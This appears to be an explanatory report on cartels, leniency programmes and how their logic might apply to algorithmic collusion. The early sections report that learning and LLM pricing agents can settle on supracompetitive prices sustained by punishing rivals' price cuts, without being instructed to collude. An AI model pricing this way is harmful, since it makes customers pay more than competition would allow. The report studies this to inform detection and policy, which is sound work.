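# Cartel detection and leniency as a model for finding collusion among AI pricing agents

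## What is collusion, and why is it hard to find?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Competition law forbids such agreements, so the members keep them secret. To break up a cartel, an authority must find evidence that every member has good reason to hide.

Software adds a different difficulty because it may raise prices without any agreement between firms. Many firms now use a pricing agent, a program that chooses prices or bids on the firm's behalf. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online booksellers whose managers each buy a learning program. Neither manager knows that the other has bought one, and neither could explain how the program works. After some months of trial and error, the programs settle on high prices, profits rise, and both managers leave the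 software running. Customers pay more than they would under competition, although nobody has agreed to anything. The story is hypothetical, but experiments with pricing agents have since produced similar outcomes.

### Collusion with and without an agreement

Economists define collusion more broadly than the law does. By Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting, however they arrived at those strategies. Collusion is explicit when firms reach coordination by communicating or agreeing, as a cartel does, and tacit when they sustain it only by watching and responding to each other's prices. For example, two filling stations across the road from each other could keep their prices high this way without their owners ever speaking.

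The law forbids explicit collusion and generally permits tacit collusion. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts now read as a ban on agreements to limit competition, and the European Union's treaty has a similar ban. Courts look for a "meeting of minds", and Harrington notes that they almost never find one without some sign that the firms communicated. In a 1988 ruling, Judge Stephen Breyer called tacit collusion undesirable but saw no workable remedy, because a court would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors would react. Tacit collusion is also hard to prove. When one filling station raises its price and another follows, the second owner may be accepting an invitation to collude, or both may be paying more for wholesale petrol. If the law punished parallel price rises themselves, firms could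 not tell in advance whether they were breaking it. Britain has a partial solution, because its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to impose remedies after a market investigation without showing that the firms reached any understanding, according to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026).

### Why a high price can hold

No court will enforce a cartel agreement, and each member can profit by breaking it. So we need to explain why collusion survives, and the explanation is the same whether or not the firms ever spoke to each other.

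Suppose two firms sell identical products, and let M be the profit a monopolist would earn in one round of trading. If both charge the monopoly price, they split the customers and each earns M/2. A firm that charges a cent less gets every customer and earns almost M. If the firms competed for only one round, each would undercut the other until the price fell to cost. But suppose they compete round after round, and each charges the monopoly price until someone cuts it, then charges no more than cost forever. A firm that cuts its price now earns almost M once and nothing afterwards, whereas if neither firm cuts, each earns M/2 in every round.

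Which is worth more depends on how much the firm cares about later profit. Economists measure this with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Staying in line is worth

M/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/2) / (1 − δ),

and cheating is worth M. The firm stays in line if (M/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

With n firms, each earns only M/n by colluding, and the same steps give δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three firms and nine tenths for ten. This is one reason to worry most about markets with few sellers. The discount factor also depends on the length of a round. Profit a year away may be worth noticeably less than profit today, but profit an hour away is worth almost the same, so firms that can see and respond to a price cut within an hour have a discount factor close to 1.

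Punishment holds the price up by making a rival's price cut unprofitable. It need not last forever. Harrington gives an example with two possible prices. If both firms charge the low price, each earns 2, and if both charge the high price, each earns 4. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. If firms respond to a cut with one round of low prices and then return to the high price, the cheating firm gains 2 in the first round (6 instead of 4) and loses 2 in the next (2 instead of 4), so any firm that discounts the future at all would still cheat. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.62, and permanent punishment is enough if δ is at least 1/2.

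### Three kinds of pricing agent

A rule like "charge the high price if we both did so last round, otherwise go low" takes a line or two of code. Software can therefore carry out a scheme of reward and punishment as well as any manager can. Whether it would develop one unprompted is less obvious and depends on the kind of agent.

The simplest agents follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as staying one per cent below the cheapest rival but never going under a set floor. If a fixed rule punishes price cuts, someone chose to make it do so. Such tools have been common for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

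A Q-learning agent starts without a strategy and learns one by trial and error. It keeps a table with one entry for each combination of the prices both firms charged last round and a price it might charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the agent moves the entry it just used part of the way towards the profit it received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the new situation. It usually charges the price with the highest entry for the current situation, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time goes on. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The agents that Calvano and colleagues built needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, which few firms could afford in a live market.

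An LLM agent does not need the long training, because a large language model has already been trained on a vast body of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer built such agents for *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In each round, the model receives the product's cost, up to 100 rounds of market history, its own notes from the previous round, and a written instruction to maximise long-run profit. It replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The instruction does not mention colluding, punishing rivals or avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

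### The standard test market

Much of the research on these agents uses one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues set up for Q-learning. Later experimenters kept it, including Fish and colleagues, and Lee and Park (2026) in *Faithful yet Collusive*. Two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make, and a firm that undercuts its rival wins some but not all of the rival's customers. A product with price p gets the weight exp((2 − p)/0.25), buying nothing gets the weight 1, and each option's share of the customers is its weight divided by the sum of all three.

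The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, about 1.47, at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its own price alone. It is well above cost because the products differ. The two firms' joint profit is highest at the monopoly price, about 1.92. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

To compare experiments, researchers place average profit on a scale between these landmarks:

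collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The index is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. With 100 potential customers, the two firms together earn 44.6 per round at the Nash price and 67.5 at the monopoly price. (*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives the same two figures but labels them as profit per agent; by the demand formula they are totals.) A pair of agents that together earned 60 would score (60 − 44.6) / (67.5 − 44.6), or about 0.67. The index falls below 0 if firms undercut each other to below the Nash price. It also falls if they price above the monopoly level. Two firms that both charged 2.10, well above the monopoly price, would together earn 63 and score only 0.80, so the index alone would make their customers look better off than they are.

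The threshold of 1/2 applies to identical products, so it does not hold in this market. A firm that cheats wins only part of its rival's sales, which makes cheating less tempting, but a punished firm still earns the Nash profit, which makes punishment milder. On balance, collusion is easier than with identical products. Calvano and colleagues put the critical discount factor at about 0.40 if punishment is permanent, and they gave their agents a discount factor of 0.95.

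### Why a high price proves little

A high index, or a price far above 1.47, shows that buyers are paying too much, but not that the sellers are colluding. In Harrington's clearest counterexample, a government sets a minimum price, and every firm then charges more than the competitive price without punishing anyone.

With software, a more likely innocent explanation is that the agents perform poorly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning agents chose how much to produce. The agents restricted output, as colluding firms would. But agents with no memory and no regard for the future restricted it even more, and an agent that cannot remember a rival's move cannot punish it. They had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. Similarly, the revenue-management systems that airlines and hotels use can charge too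 much if they ignore competitors when estimating demand, because they then underestimate how readily customers will leave. The design of an experiment can also raise the index slightly. When agents must choose from a grid of 15 prices, choosing the price just above the Nash price gives an index of about 0.12.

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly enough to include both cases. Their definition covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. This suits anyone concerned with the buyer, who pays the same either way. But the two cases call for different responses. If an agent overcharges by mistake, it loses profit, and its owner has every reason to replace it. The owner will keep an agent that overcharges because its rival would punish a price cut, since that agent is doing well for its owner.

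So the evidence that matters is what would happen if one firm cut its price. Market data lack this evidence when the threat of punishment works, because no firm cuts its price and the punishment never takes place. Fish and colleagues note that a record of their own agents' prices holds only the moves the agents made, not the threats they never had to carry out. Harrington says much the same of human managers, whose strategies an investigator has to guess from the prices they charged. Courts therefore fell back on looking for communication, which sometimes leaves a trace.

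### How many cartels get caught?

Nobody knows how many cartels there are. A few countries, including Finland and Norway, once allowed cartels and required them to register, so researchers can count them. Everywhere else, researchers must estimate the total from the cartels that authorities caught.

The usual method starts from how long the caught cartels lasted. It assumes that every cartel has the same risk of ending in any given year, so the average lifetime is one divided by that risk. If cartels last six years on average, the yearly risk is about 17 per cent. Bryant and Eckard introduced the method in 1991 and estimated a yearly risk of 13 to 17 per cent, using 184 US convictions from 1961 to 1988. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, estimated 12.9 to 13.3 per cent for the European Union. The newest estimate, by Galano and García Oré (2026) in *Probability of Cartel Detection*,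 is higher, at 18 to 31 per cent for Peru.

Lawyers and economists have long quoted these figures as the yearly chance that a cartel gets caught. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …?*, showed that this is a mistake, one Harrington had also made. Cartels also collapse without being discovered, when members quarrel or the market changes, and the lifetimes of caught cartels can be used to estimate only the combined yearly risk of collapse and discovery. If that risk is 17 per cent, it may be that cartels never collapse and authorities discover 17 per cent of them each year, so that every cartel is eventually caught. But the same average lifetime would result if 16 per cent collapsed each year and authorities discovered 1 per cent, and then about 94 per cent would escape. The published rates are therefore upper bounds on the chance of discovery,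 and the share of cartels that escapes could be almost anything.

In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) borrowed a technique from ecologists, who catch some animals, mark them, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in later catches. Ormosi treated a firm's first exposure in a cartel as the marking, and looked for the same firms in later cases. Of the 492 firms in the data, all caught by the European Commission up to 2005, 94 were repeat offenders. The estimated chance of capture was below 20 per cent in all but three of the years studied, and often below 10. This too is an upper bound, since it describes only firms that were caught at least once, and firms that are never caught are presumably harder to catch. It is also a yearly rate, although the abstract says that less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered, which sounds like a share of the total. The difference is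 large, since a 15 per cent chance of capture each year would mean that 62 per cent of cartels that ran for six years were caught.

Davies and Ormosi estimated that authorities detect at most one sixth of the total potential harm from cartels. But that total seems to include the harm that cartels would have caused if the fear of penalties had not prevented them, so the estimate is not a detection rate either.

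This uncertainty matters because some authorities set fines by dividing the illegal profit by the chance of detection. The fine should be at least four times the profit if the chance is 25 per cent, the midpoint of the estimate for Peru, and twenty times if it is 5 per cent. Galano and García Oré report that Peru's rules have assumed a chance between 26 and 54 per cent since 2021, with no explanation of where the range came from. By their estimate, the resulting fines are too low to deter collusion, and the shortfall is larger if that estimate is an upper bound.

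Conviction counts are ambiguous because, as Ormosi points out, a rise in cases may mean either that the authority is catching a larger share of cartels or that more firms are forming them. Tacit collusion is generally legal, so it doesn't lead to convictions, and the estimates above don't measure how common it is among people or pricing agents.

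## How does a leniency programme make cartel members confess?

Cartel members hold the evidence that an authority lacks. Unlike a lone criminal, firms that fix prices together have to coordinate and watch each other. As Spagnolo points out in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, each firm therefore ends up with information that could convict the others. Firms even keep incriminating records on purpose, for instance to convince suspicious partners that they have not cheated.

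A leniency programme gives members a reason to hand over this evidence. The authority waives or reduces the penalty for a member that reports the cartel and cooperates, and normally only the first to report gets immunity, also called full leniency. Prosecutors have for centuries offered lighter sentences in exchange for testimony, but mostly to suspects they had already caught. A leniency programme is a standing public offer that is also open to firms nobody suspects.

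### From discretion to automatic immunity

The US Department of Justice introduced the first leniency programme in 1978, and few firms used it. The department kept wide discretion over who would receive leniency, so a firm could not tell whether confessing would earn it leniency. A firm also had to come forward before an investigation began.

In 1993 the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first member to report a cartel that the department was not yet investigating. The first member could also qualify after an investigation had begun, if the department did not yet have evidence "likely to result in a sustainable conviction". Immunity now also covered employees who cooperated, who could otherwise go to prison for price-fixing. From 1994 an employee could also apply alone, leaving the company and its other managers open to prosecution, so a firm had reason to confess before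 one of its staff did. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) cites official figures showing that applications rose from about one a year to one a month in the first year, and to about two a month by 1999.

The European Commission adopted a programme in 1996 and repeated the early American mistake of leaving the size of the reward to the authority's discretion. A firm that confessed before an investigation could expect a discount of between 75 and 100 per cent on its fine. In 2002 the Commission began offering almost automatic immunity to the first firm and asked for less evidence, and the rate of applications rose about tenfold. By 2021 at least 51 jurisdictions had a programme, judging by the data in Lapenta (2023), *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

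### What an applicant must do, and what it gets

An applicant begins by securing its place in the queue, because much depends on being first. Many authorities grant a marker, which holds that place for a limited time while the firm's lawyers interview staff and collect documents.

The firm must then supply evidence. Under the European rules of 2002, a firm that applied before an investigation had to give the Commission enough evidence to start one, while a firm that applied later had to give it enough to prove the infringement. After that, the applicant must keep cooperating while the authority builds its case against the other members.

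Later applicants do much worse. The US programme offers them no leniency, although a court may reduce the sentence of a firm that helps the prosecution. European programmes give smaller discounts for useful additional evidence. De Cooman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence & Detection of Anticompetitive Behaviours*, sets out a scale on which the second firm saves 30 to 50 per cent of its fine, the third 20 to 30 per cent, and any others up to 20 per cent. Once an investigation has started, even the first firm may save as little as 30 per cent.

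Customers can still sue a cartel member that has immunity from fines. Until 2004, a US leniency applicant could owe them three times the damage done by the whole cartel, including damage to its partners' customers. A law passed that year limited the applicant's liability to the actual damage on its own sales, but its partners could still owe three times the whole cartel's damage.

The US excluded ringleaders from leniency, perhaps partly because juries distrust such witnesses. The European Commission has treated them as eligible since 2002, unless they forced other firms to join the cartel. Spagnolo sees an advantage in the European rule, because members cannot safely trust one another if even the ringleader can confess.

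### The confession game

Suppose a cartel has two members. Each faces a fine of 100 if convicted and expects another 30 in profit if the cartel continues. The first to confess pays no fine but loses the 30, and the other pays the full 100. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being treated as first, so each expects to pay 50.

If both stay silent, the expected payoff to each depends on how likely the authority is to catch them without help. Silence is worth 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 to each if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, and 30 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 if it is 40 per cent.

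| What one member does | If the other stays silent | If the other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, 20% chance of detection | 10 | −100 |
| Stays silent, 40% chance of detection | −10 | −100 |
| Confesses | 0 | −50 |

At 20 per cent, a member does best by copying its partner. If the partner stays silent, silence earns 10 and confession earns nothing. If the partner confesses, silence costs 100 and confession costs 50. Joint silence and joint confession are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by switching alone, and the members will prefer silence if they trust each other. At 40 per cent, confession is better whatever the partner does. Both members confess and lose 50 each on average, although they would have lost only 10 each if both had stayed silent. This prisoner's dilemma begins at 30 per cent, where the expected fine equals the profit still to come.

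Leniency therefore needs an independent risk of detection. If the authority never caught a cartel on its own, silence would be worth the full 30 and immunity would give no firm a reason to confess. *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) reaches the same result in a much fuller model. In practice, a successful programme can undermine itself. Lapenta warns that authorities may move staff from other kinds of detection to leniency cases, which makes firms less afraid of being caught and so less inclined to confess.

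A member may also confess because it fears that its partner will. Suppose it believes the partner will confess with probability q. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, silence is worth 10 − 110q and confession is worth −50q, so the member should confess if q is above one sixth. With no chance of detection, q would have to exceed three eighths. A greater risk of detection therefore makes the cartel more fragile even where silence is still an equilibrium, because less suspicion is enough to make a member confess.

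Harrington (2013), in *Corporate Leniency Programs when Firms have Private Information*, separates two motives for confessing, calling fear of conviction the "prosecution effect" and fear that another firm will apply for leniency the "pre-emption effect". An authority may be able to strengthen both fears by concealing how little it knows. In the model of *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, cartel members do not know how strong the case against them is, and some confess even when the authority had no chance of finding hard evidence.

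The example also helps to explain why the early programmes failed. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, joint silence costs each member 10, so a firm will confess only if confessing costs less than 10, which requires a discount of more than 90 per cent. A firm promised a discount somewhere between 75 and 100 per cent could not have known whether confessing would cost it less than staying silent.

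### What changes when an investigation opens

Suppose an authority investigates one industry in five each year and convicts half of the cartels it investigates. Before an investigation opens, a cartel has a 10 per cent chance of conviction, and staying silent is worth 20 in the example. Once an investigation opens, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the value of silence falls to −20, so a cartel that previously preferred silence may now want to confess.

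Motta and Polo built their model around this jump. The authority in their model has a fixed budget, which it divides between opening many cases and investigating each one thoroughly. A confession makes conviction certain and shortens the case from two periods to one, which frees staff to open others. But leniency also lowers the fines that colluding firms expect to pay, so some firms that full fines would have deterred form a cartel and plan to confess if the authority investigates.

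Whether leniency is worthwhile depends on the authority's budget. An authority that can afford to deter every cartel with full fines should not offer leniency. One with less money should offer it and waive the whole fine. An authority with very little money gains nothing from leniency, because firms under investigation don't expect it to prove its case.

In this model, leniency has no effect if firms must apply before an investigation begins, because nothing has changed since they decided to collude and so they have no new reason to confess. This fits the failure of the 1978 programme, but it fits Europe poorly because about half of the applications after the 2002 reform came before an investigation, as Spagnolo notes. The model's result depends on assuming that a firm that undercuts its partners can no longer be fined for its part in the cartel or report the cartel. In reality, a firm can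 undercut its partners and apply for leniency at the same time.

Chen and Rey allow for this. They use the market for identical products described earlier, in which a firm that undercuts its one rival doubles its profit for a round and earns nothing afterwards. Let G be each member's cartel profit per round, F the fine, p the chance of detection and δ the discount factor. Without leniency, a firm stays in the cartel if

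(G − pF) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2G − pF.

If it can cheat and claim immunity in the same round, it no longer risks the fine, and the condition becomes

(G − pF) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2G.

With a fine of 100, a 15 per cent chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9, an authority without a leniency programme deters cartels that would earn each member less than about 17 per round. Offering immunity raises that threshold only slightly, to about 19.

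A reward would help more, and Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) proposes using the fines on the other members to reward the first one to report. In the confession game, any reward above 30 makes confession better than joint silence, even if the authority would never have found the cartel. In theory, large enough fines and rewards could deter every cartel without inspections. Motta and Polo considered it politically unfeasible to pay firms that had broken the law.

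### Why more leniency can mean higher penalties

Many cartels that formed after 1993 later confessed, but none would have if the risk of detection had never changed. *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (Harrington, 2008) therefore uses a model in which the strength of the authority's case varies from year to year. In this model, firms collude while the case is weak, stop when it becomes strong enough, and confess if the chance of conviction is greater than the share of the fine that the first confessor must pay.

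Leniency affects such a cartel in three ways. It protects a firm that cheats on the cartel and reports it, which makes cheating more attractive. It reduces the fine that a loyal member can expect if the cartel collapses and every member applies for leniency, which makes collusion more attractive. But it can also start a race to confess that leaves the members worse off.

Greater leniency can first raise the expected fine and then lower it. In a simple example, two firms have just stopped colluding, and each faces a fine of 100 with a 40 per cent chance of conviction. If the first to confess must pay 50, each firm prefers to wait, with an expected fine of 40. If the first to confess pays only 30, each firm wants to confess whatever the other does. One then pays 30 and the other 100, so the expected fine rises to 65. If the first to confess pays nothing, the expected fine falls to 50.

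Despite these opposing effects, Harrington finds that full immunity for the first firm is usually best. In his model, it is always best if the cartel has at least three members and each higher chance of conviction is no more likely than the one below it. He constructed an example in which waiving 43 per cent of the fine worked better than waiving all of it, but the difference was tiny, and near-certain convictions had to be far more common than weak cases. He looked for a more plausible counterexample and could not find one.

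Harrington also argues against discounts for later applicants. A firm that betrays a working cartel is first in the queue anyway, so a discount for the second or third doesn't encourage betrayal and only reduces the fines of members who stayed loyal until the end. Chen and Rey agree, but Harrington's model assumes that one confession always secures a conviction. If an authority needs a second witness to win, the European discounts may be justified.

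### How leniency can backfire

The simplest danger is that leniency makes collusion cheaper, because an authority with a strong case may give away a fine it would have collected. Harrington derives a rule for when to refuse immunity. Suppose two firms each face a fine of 100 and race to confess, with immunity for the first. Each expects to pay 50. If the authority has an 80 per cent chance of convicting them without a confession, refusing immunity to both raises the expected fine to 80. With two firms, it should therefore refuse once its chance of conviction exceeds one half. With ten firms, nine pay in full and the average fine in a race is 90, so it should offer immunity until its chance reaches 90 per cent.

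Chen and Rey similarly recommend offering leniency after an investigation opens if the investigation would probably fail without a confession. They find that this offer should sometimes be more generous than the one available before the investigation, which is the reverse of European practice. But for less patient firms, whose cartels are already fragile, leniency during an investigation is worthwhile only if investigations are also frequent.

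Leniency may also help a cartel survive, because members may use it to discipline each other. Suppose several builders rig a single auction for a batch of public contracts. They may not bid against each other again for years, so they cannot threaten a cheat with a price war. Without leniency, they could not believably threaten to report the cheat to the authority either, since the firm that reported would pay the full fine itself. A discount on that fine makes the threat believable, which may hold the ring together.

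In an ordinary market, a firm that undercuts its cartel chooses when to do so, and can therefore report the cartel before its partners find out. This strategy can fail in public procurement. Spagnolo notes that under US and European rules the authority must rerun a rigged auction, so a firm that undercuts the ring and reports it loses the contracts it has just won. In his analysis, a reward for reporting would solve this problem. If each member would profit from reporting even a partner that had kept its word, members could not trust each other's promises of silence, and the ring could not form.

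Rewards also carry a risk, however, because firms might collude and confess repeatedly. With the numbers used earlier (a fine of 100, a 15 per cent chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9), Chen and Rey's formula gives an ideal reward of about 55. This deters cartels that would earn each member less than about 26 per round, compared with 19 under plain immunity. But if the reward is 100, the whole of the other firm's fine, as *Divide et Impera* proposes, two firms that confess together every round, each with an even chance of being first, pay nothing on average, so the law does not deter them from colluding. Chen and Rey cite a laboratory experiment in which most players did collude and report systematically when the terms were too generous.

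The disagreement over large rewards depends on whether the firms can keep to such a plan. Chen and Rey assume that they confess on schedule and that neither tries to confess before the other. With 100 for the first to confess and a fine of 100 for the other, each would be strongly tempted to try, and a cartel that could not prevent this would be back in the race that leniency is supposed to start. Firms that meet in many markets might avoid the race by taking turns to confess. That would be harder to arrange in a country that imprisons managers, since a manager from a losing firm would go to jail each time.

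Refusing leniency to repeat offenders, as Greece has done, makes the programme useless in Chen and Rey's model. The firms confess once, after which none of them can qualify again. Each then knows that its partners have nothing to gain by reporting, so the new cartel is as stable as if leniency did not exist. Chen and Rey instead recommend watching an exposed industry closely for some years, so that the firms cannot start again straight away. Cartels that confess regularly spend more time under scrutiny than cartels that stay silent, so this policy hurts them more, and the authority can offer better terms to the first firm to confess without inviting abuse.

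## Does leniency uncover and deter cartels?

The leniency programmes of the 1990s and 2000s produced many confessions, but confessions, like convictions, can also rise because more firms are colluding. Leniency deters collusion only if it reduces the total number of cartels, including those that nobody finds. Economists have tried to infer changes in that total from the timing of discoveries, and have also set up cartels in laboratories, where they can count them all.

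### What the timing of discoveries shows

Suppose an economy has 1,000 industries. Each year 5 per cent of the competitive industries form a cartel, 10 per cent of existing cartels collapse unnoticed, and the authority discovers another 10 per cent. The economy then settles at 200 cartels and 20 discoveries a year.

Now a leniency programme doubles the yearly chance of discovery to 20 per cent. Discoveries jump to 40 in the first year because the 200 old cartels are still there, then fall as the number of cartels shrinks. If industries keep forming cartels as readily as before, discoveries settle at about 29 a year, well above the old level of 20. They return to 20 only if the yearly rate of cartel formation drops from 5 to about 3.3 per cent. We can therefore judge detection from the first jump and deterrence from the later level.

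Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied this kind of reasoning to 20 years of US charges against cartels. As Lapenta recounts, discoveries rose immediately after the 1993 reform and then quickly fell to their earlier level. The rise remained after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the budget of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the fines it imposed. Miller concluded that leniency had probably improved both detection and deterrence.

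The evidence that leniency uncovers cartels is stronger than the evidence that it deters them. The inference about deterrence holds only if the chance of discovery stayed high. If that chance doubled for a few years and then returned to 10 per cent, discoveries in the example would also return to 20 a year, even though leniency had deterred nobody. This could happen if the programme exposed a stock of old cartels and the remaining ones learned to keep their members loyal. Lapenta adds that the method assumes discovered cartels are representative of the rest, which nobody can check.

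The evidence for Europe is weaker still. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, contrast Miller's result with that of the economist Brenner, who found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Commission introduced its programme in 1996. Brenner's data stop in 2003, too early to show much effect of the 2002 reform, so they mostly reflect the early programme, with its uncertain discounts.

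The chance of discovery might fall if leniency cases draw staff away from other detection, a danger that Harrington and the economist Myong-Hun Chang have modelled. Suppose the authority in the example can handle 20 cases a year, and 12 of them now come from members of cartels that were already breaking up. That leaves staff for only 8 cases of its own, so a stable cartel's chance of discovery drops from 10 per cent to 4. The authority closes as many cases as before, but it is less likely to catch the cartels that do the most harm.

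In their models, as Lapenta summarises them, leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays the same. But leniency can increase the number if penalties are low and leniency cases need about as much work as other cases.

Authorities came to depend on confessions. Lapenta cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, in which all but two investigations began with an immunity application. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications, and another eight came from inspections that such applications had prompted.

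### Cartels in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play a pricing game for money. Each player ran one of two firms with similar products and chose a whole-number price from 0 to 12. At the Nash price of 3 each firm earned 100 points per round, and at the monopoly price of 9 each earned 180. If one player cut the price from 9 to 7 while the other stayed at 9, the first earned 296 points and the other earned 20.

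After each round, a pair had an 85 per cent chance of staying together, which works like a discount factor of 0.85. Players can sustain the monopoly price in this game if the discount factor is at least about 0.59, calculated using the method in the first section, so collusion was possible for players who trusted each other.

Before setting prices, a pair of players could open a chat window if both wanted to. They could use it only to state the lowest price they would accept, and the resulting agreement was not binding. Opening the window counted as forming a cartel.

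Bigoni and colleagues compared four legal regimes:

- Under the first, collusion was legal.
- Under the second, the authority had a 10 per cent chance of catching a cartel in each round and fined both members 200 points. A member could also report the cartel, but then paid the fine too.
- Under leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half.
- Under the reward regime, a member who reported alone also received the other's fine.

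Players could report secretly, after choosing a price but before the other player saw it, or publicly, once both prices were known.

| | Collusion legal | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a cartel that formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Pairs in a cartel, average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
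| Players who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price, all pairs | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Fines prevented many cartels and leniency prevented many more, but buyers gained almost nothing. The average price was higher with fines than with no law. Leniency only brought it back to about the level with no law, because the cartels that still formed charged more.

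The figure of 7.02 exaggerates this. A cartel was counted as over once someone reported it, so prices in the price war that followed a report counted as competitive prices, while prices in an unreported cartel's price war counted as cartel prices. A fairer comparison uses only the rounds in which a pair talked for the first time. Cartel prices in those rounds averaged 5.93 where collusion was legal, 6.99 with fines and 6.66 with leniency. The law still seems to have made the surviving cartels more expensive for buyers.

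Under fines alone, the reason seems to be that players could use the fine to punish anyone who undercut the cartel price. Victims of a price cut publicly reported the cartel 29 per cent of the time, even though they also lost 200 points by doing so. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, average cartel prices in the Rome sessions dropped from 5.03 to 3.55. In another version, players met a new partner every round, so victims had nothing to gain from punishing a cheat. They reported even more often, which suggests that they acted more from anger than from calculation.

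Under leniency, about 70 per cent of the players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel, and in the last five rounds more than 90 per cent did. Pairs almost never colluded again after a report, whereas under fines alone close to 40 per cent of convicted cartels formed again at once. A player who betrayed an established cartel later earned about 119 points per round under leniency, compared with 160 under fines. Players apparently learned that betrayal reduced their later earnings, so those who risked forming a cartel tended to keep to it.

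In an earlier experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, by contrast, leniency reduced both cartel prices and the number of cartels. Their players stayed in the same group of three throughout and could report only after seeing one another's prices. Real firms can report before their partners discover a price cut, so the later experiment is more realistic in this respect.

Its penalties were mild, however. The average pair stayed together for just under seven rounds, and over that time each member of a successful cartel could expect to earn about 530 points more than under competition. A fine of 200 points would take away less than half of that gain.

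A follow-up, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), found that under leniency a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding one by itself.

The confession game supports the same conclusion. With no outside detection, a member should confess once the chance of betrayal reaches three in eight if the fine is 100, but only one in six if the fine is 300. Bigoni and colleagues likewise attribute most of the deterrence under leniency to fear of betrayal by a partner, whereas the chance of detection mattered more without leniency.

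### Do rewards work better?

Only the reward regime clearly helped buyers. Players formed 120 cartels under it, and in 118 of them someone reported in the first round. One more cartel lasted until the second round, and in the remaining one neither player reported for the rest of the pair's time together. Average prices fell to 3.97, significantly below the level with no law.

Players more often asked to talk to each other under rewards than under leniency, partly because many wanted a partner to betray. These players agreed on a high price, undercut it, reported the cartel and collected the other player's fine.

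Bigoni and colleagues also looked for the prearranged confessions that worried Chen and Rey. No pair of players took turns reporting, although the fines and rewards would have cancelled out if they had.

This is only partly reassuring, because players could send nothing but prices through the chat window and could not propose taking turns, whereas managers can say whatever they like to each other. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Cooper and Kühn in which free conversation made collusion more stable and effective. Players could threaten each other explicitly, and could scold each other instead of starting a costly price war. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten had also found that rewards did not reduce the number of cartels, although each group in their experiment played only one round and so could not learn that partners would report.

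### Why did applications fall?

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta, and by 65 per cent across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, since applications in 2019 were already 42 per cent below their 2015 level.

Leniency applications have partly recovered since. The OECD's review of the decade to 2024, which leaves out US applications, shows them rising by 12, 23 and 58 per cent in 2021, 2022 and 2023, then falling by 20 per cent in 2024. Compounding the yearly changes puts 2024 about 37 per cent below 2015. OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 immunity and leniency cases decided in 2025, up from 21 in 2024, but a decision can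 come years after the application.

Lawyers often blame damages suits for the fall in leniency applications. A firm with immunity seldom appeals against the authority's decision, so the finding against it becomes final sooner and customers can sue it before the other cartel members. In most of the nine EU countries that Lapenta examined, applications fell after the country made such suits easier, but in some of them the fall began before the change.

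Competition Policy International (2022) points out that applications also fell in the United States, where customers had been able to sue for decades. In an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, which Lapenta describes, there were fewer leniency applications and cartels were more stable when victims could claim damages, but the drop in applications was not statistically significant. Damages suits have probably discouraged some firms from applying, but they don't explain the recovery of 2022 and 2023 well, because customers could still sue.

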